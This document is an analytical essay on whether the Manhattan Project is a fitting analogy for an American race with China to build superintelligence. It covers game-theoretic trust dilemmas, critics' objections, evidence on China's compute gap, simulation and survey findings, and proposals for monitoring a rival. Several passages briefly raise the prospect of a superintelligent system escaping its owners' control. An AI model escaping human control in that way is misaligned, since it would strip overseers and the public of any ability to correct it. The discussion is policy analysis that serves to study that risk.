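American officials who call for a new Manhattan Project hope to repeat the success of the first one. Other writers take the same history as a warning. Some critics reject the comparison for either purpose, and others reply that China is a real competitor, even if Germany was not.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the usual assumptions behind the case for racing and ask what follows from them. People who want the United States to race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task, assume that the first country to have it would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons. They also assume that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

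If both assumptions are true, a rival that sees an American project nearing completion has good reason to sabotage or attack it. The United States would avoid this danger in only three cases. The rival might not know what was coming, but then it would not be racing. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely when it needs enormous data centres. Or the rival might expect to win, but then the race would have to be so close that nobody had time for safety.

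An advantage that large creates two more dangers. A system that could defeat the strongest armies would also threaten its owner if it escaped control, and it would probably have improved too fast for safety methods to keep up. If it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, so the project could end the democracy it was meant to defend.

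Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one that held back gets 0. (Their printed table seems to swap the last two figures, but their argument needs them this way round.) Let q be the chance that the other state holds back. Restraint is then worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Restraint is better when

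10q > 1 + q, which means q > 1/9

By this reasoning, a state should hold back even if it thinks there is only a 12 per cent chance that its rival will do the same, so an agreement could survive with imperfect inspections.

The result depends heavily on the score of 0 for losing the race. Someone who fears permanent domination by China would set it much lower. At −50, with the other figures unchanged, a state should hold back only if it is at least 87 per cent sure that its rival will too. The two authors would answer that a mutual race is nearly as bad as losing, and most of the disagreement about racing is over whether that is true.

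They also give an example in which a state builds despite the danger. The United States thinks its own superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of escaping control. If it does not build, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, with a result it considers equally bad, so it builds. But the example treats the 20 per cent as fixed. If an agreement with inspections cut it to 5 per cent, holding back would be safer. Holding back would also be safer, even without an agreement, if hurrying raised the American risk above 20 per cent.

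In *Why would anyone build it?*, the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita (2026) also finds the atomic scientists' reasons, as recorded in Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, eerily similar to those of AI developers. He is more pessimistic about the resemblance, and concludes that if superintelligence is possible, people will very probably build it.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, treats the old mistake as one that better organisation could prevent. The paper takes no position on whether the US government should run a single project to build AGI, but proposes safeguards in case it does. One is an intelligence office to track China's progress, separate from the people building the system so that nobody can exaggerate the threat to justify going faster. The paper's example of a recent false alarm is the panic over DeepSeek's R1 model in January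 2025. Later analysis suggested that simply extrapolating existing trends would have predicted the model's performance.

### Objections to the comparison

Rebecca Gibbons, a specialist in nuclear policy, thinks the comparison is misdirecting AI policy but finds it useful in one respect (*The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026). An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. But a model, unlike an atomic bomb, is released to the public, and its harm comes later, when many people use it for their own purposes.

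The economic historian Adam Tooze objects that the analogy is comforting. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) writes that people who invoke the Manhattan Project are choosing a story in which the West won, and that they say less about Hiroshima. He made the full argument in a Financial Times article, published in Arabic by the newspaper Al Bayan as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* (Tooze, 2026). He argues that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities, but that the danger to civilisation came only with the hydrogen bomb. The Manhattan Project was also a model of state-run industry, while AI grew out of search engines and advertising, and its leaders are businessmen with large conflicts of interest. Tooze cites a colleague's remark that cancelling the wartime project would not have crashed the stock market.

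This is a good objection to the official version of the analogy, but it makes one part of the nuclear record more relevant. Contractors and the armed services wanted new weapons for reasons unrelated to the Soviet Union. Similarly, investors and lenders in AI would lose money in a slowdown even if China had no AI industry.

Paul Scharre, who studies military technology, objected more narrowly in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military AI didn't fit the term "arms race". Political scientists use the term for rivals whose military spending grows unusually fast, and AI took up only a small part of defence budgets. Scharre still thought that believing in a race could do harm, because it could lead countries to use military AI before testing it properly. AI spending has grown enormously since then, but most of it is commercial.

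The National Interest (2025) argues that officials have learned the wrong lesson from the Manhattan Project. It attributes the bomb to decades of open science and government-funded basic research, rather than to three hurried years of work. That is a reason to fund universities and welcome foreign scientists, which has little to do with racing.

### The rival is real this time

Dario Amodei's version of the argument, made in essays in 2024 and 2026, does not depend on the nuclear analogy. Germany had no industrial bomb programme, but China already has capable AI models that anyone can download. Even Belfield and Ruhl, in their sceptical 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called China's government a very real threat and wanted the United States to stay prepared.

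In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the danger of AI was itself a reason to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his argument that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it for extra safety work at the most dangerous moment. Washington could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. The argument is serious because a country that is only a week ahead cannot stop for six months without losing its lead.

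Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes too much. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and then accept American terms. The American government would also have to use its lead to work on safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in that. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that China would attack, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba.

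Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also treat China as a serious rival, but in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they advise the United States against rushing to build superintelligence. They expect each power to be able to sabotage the other's data centres and think this could deter both from trying to dominate, much as the fear of retaliation deters nuclear attack. They also want the United States to strengthen its own AI industry and keep dangerous systems away from terrorists. They warn that fear of falling behind could lead officials to accept "a double-digit risk of losing control".

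Schmidt, a former head of Google, had already helped spread the idea of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists him among the technology leaders, investors and foundations that shaped the Biden administration's thinking about China, so his claims about China need independent evidence.

### What an analogy can do

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz sorts them by the problem they address: the early control of a new technology, international security, treaties and institutions, and domestic safety rules. Most of the studies also acknowledge large differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI is software with uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and experts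 disagree about its dangers.

Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even so. It supplies concepts such as deterrence and warnings about approaches that fail, and it makes ambitious proposals respectable, since governments once seriously discussed putting all dangerous atomic work under an international authority. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be alike. One of the warnings applies directly to Amodei's plan to slow down while denying chips to China. The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead, and one study in the review concludes that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that does the same.

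The review includes only studies that draw lessons from the analogy, so it cannot show how often the analogy misleads people. The analogy also cannot supply a probability, because the nuclear record contains only a few races and historians cannot rerun them. The record can show which questions officials forgot to ask about a rival, but answering them for China requires evidence about China.

### The five premises again

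The rival argument needs five premises, and AI differs from the nuclear cases on each of them.

| Premise | Germany, 1942 | Soviet hydrogen bomb, 1950 | China and AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is feasible | Good theory, no bomb yet | No working design | Strong models exist, superintelligence does not |
| The rival is building it, or will | Assumed, wrongly | Assumed, rightly | True of strong models, disputed for superintelligence |
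| The rival's having it first would be far worse | Yes, since the Americans had no bomb | Doubtful, given their atomic bombs | Depends on whether the first gets a lasting advantage |
| Our building prevents or offsets that | Only by threatening retaliation | It did not stop the Soviet bomb | A lead buys time, but rivals can copy our models |
| Hurrying costs less than the harm avoided | The main added danger was a later arms race | A faster arms race | Our own system may also do the harm |

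The second premise is easier to check than it was in 1942. Compton could only guess at German progress, while anyone can now test a Chinese model on the day of its release, and satellites can photograph data centres. But Chinese companies can also read every American announcement, whereas the Germans knew almost nothing of the Manhattan Project, so the security dilemma fits AI better than it fitted the wartime race for the bomb.

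Los Alamos had no American competitor, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also compete with each other for customers. Even if intelligence proved that China had given up, that competition would still give each company a reason to hurry. The US government could remove that reason by applying the same limits to all of them, which it cannot do to China.

The fourth premise is weaker for AI because a finished model can help the rival. The Soviet Union relied on spies to copy the Nagasaki bomb and still took four years to build its own. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the whole system at once. Even without a theft, a competitor can train its own model on a public model's answers, a method called distillation. A company that releases a model to stay ahead therefore also helps its followers catch up. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled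 Away*, warns that adversaries don't need to break into military systems if they can learn from the public models those systems are built on.

The fifth premise differs most. The atomic scientists did consider whether the first test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Compton, who had been so frightened of a German bomb, later said it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance. The physicists could calculate the risk and found it negligible, but nobody can yet do a similar calculation for superintelligence. Losing control of an American system would be a disaster even if no rival existed.

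### How close is China?

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI sites, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

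This is good evidence that China would struggle to match the largest American training runs at a single site. It is weaker evidence about China's total capacity, because it leaves out other sites, smuggled chips and computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also doesn't measure how efficiently China uses the computing power it has.

The new American chip rules suggest that the rented computers matter. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 for advanced chips bound for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to such data centres completely. If so, a large part of its capacity was outside China, where a survey of Chinese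 sites would miss it. The written rules are also an uncertain guide to which chips China can get. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

A third measure is the delay before Chinese models match American ones. Amodei puts it at 6 to 12 months, and the best downloadable Chinese models are still some months behind. Public tests cannot measure unreleased models on either side. They also cannot distinguish what a company discovered from what it copied, which matters because the rival argument is about who will be first. A company that depends on distillation may stay six months behind the leader for years without being able to overtake it, and might slow down if the leader did.

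A country that is able to race may not intend to, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see little public sign that Beijing wants to get there first, and none of the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that "US-associated actors" had constructed and promoted almost all of the story of such a race. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which mainly aims to spread AI through industry and public services, supports their view. But a month later the head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, said that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Public statements also wouldn't disclose a secret programme, and even if China is not racing today, it may start if it becomes convinced that the Americans are.

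This evidence supports a limited version of the second premise. China has capable developers who would probably reach today's American level within a year. The evidence does not show that they would get to superintelligence first if American companies slowed down for a few months. They might if the pause lasted several years, because Chinese chip production could grow a great deal in that time.

### What simulations and surveys have found

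*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on 43 games of a role-playing exercise called Intelligence Rising, run over four years. Players act for governments and technology companies as AI becomes more powerful. The races were often destabilising, and the outcome depended heavily on whether the players managed to cooperate. States that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict, a finding that Katzke and Futerman cite in support of their own argument.

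That shows intelligent people can talk themselves into a war over AI, but not how likely a real war is. The findings are the facilitators' observations, not data from a controlled experiment. Players do not have to live with a war afterwards, and the game's designers had decided in advance that radically transformative AI was possible. In a useful follow-up, facilitators would tell half the groups that their rival was far behind and see whether those groups slowed down.

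In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe report an experiment within a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. They told everyone that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. One group then read an article urging heavy investment to stay ahead, another read about the dangers of an arms race, a third read an appeal to common humanity, and a control group read no article.

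Only the article about the dangers made much difference. It reduced by 27 per cent agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The article about staying ahead had little effect, perhaps because such appeals are weak or because the opening statement had already influenced everyone. The control group also read about a race, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of the word "race". The experiment is also old, and it tested the public rather than the executives and officials who make the decisions.

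### An Alsos for AI

Nobody will be able to search Chinese laboratories as Alsos searched German ones, so an equivalent would have to work from a distance or by agreement. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests monitoring data centres' electricity use, the effect of export controls, chip smuggling, and the most important Chinese organisations and researchers.

This would be a good start, but it mostly measures capacity. The investigators would also need to find out:

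- how much computing power Chinese developers can use anywhere in the world, and how much of it goes into the largest training run;
- how good their best unreleased models are, and how much those models speed up research;
- how fast they would progress without American models to learn from;
- what their leaders have ordered and paid for, as distinct from what they say in speeches.

The third question has no close parallel in the German case, and it may be the most important. The American companies could investigate part of it by checking their own records for distillation and tracking how blocking it affects Chinese progress.

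Some doubt would remain because, as Rendall and colleagues note, AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws warnings for AI from arms control, beginning with the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year of suspicious sites, and the Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed on a number, and that summer's treaty left underground tests legal. Inspectors of AI would have a similar problem, because a data centre that serves customers looks much like one that trains a dangerous model. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would stand out by its size, but concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

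Intelligence about a rival is useful only if somebody has decided how to act on it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants detailed plans for five crises: an American pause, a threat of war, Chinese AGI, the theft of a model and an attempted coup. The list does not include the discovery that China is far behind or not trying, which is what the Alsos mission found about Germany. The paper would let the project give up the race if AGI proved too dangerous to build, but it does not say what evidence about the rival would justify giving it up.

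A developer could set such a test before its next large training run. It would name the rival, estimate how soon that rival would have a comparable model, and say which decisions depend on the estimate. It would also commit to a specific delay if the rival turned out to be further away than estimated, and name an outside body to judge the evidence.

Suppose the assessors estimate the lead over China at nine months, plus or minus three, and the developer wants to keep three months in reserve. It could wait three months on the most pessimistic estimate and six on the central one. If the lead shrank to six months, with the same margin of error, the pessimistic estimate would leave no time to wait. The promise would work better if several companies made it together or the government required it.

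China might hide its progress to keep the Americans waiting. The assessors could reduce this risk by relying on things that are hard to hide, such as power stations and chip factories, and by keeping some of their methods secret. The opposite danger is that the developer will always find some remaining doubt, as Groves did in January 1944. It would help if the permission to hurry lapsed every six months unless the assessors renewed it, because the burden would then be on the developer to show that the rival was close. A developer that named a new rival would have to make a new case.
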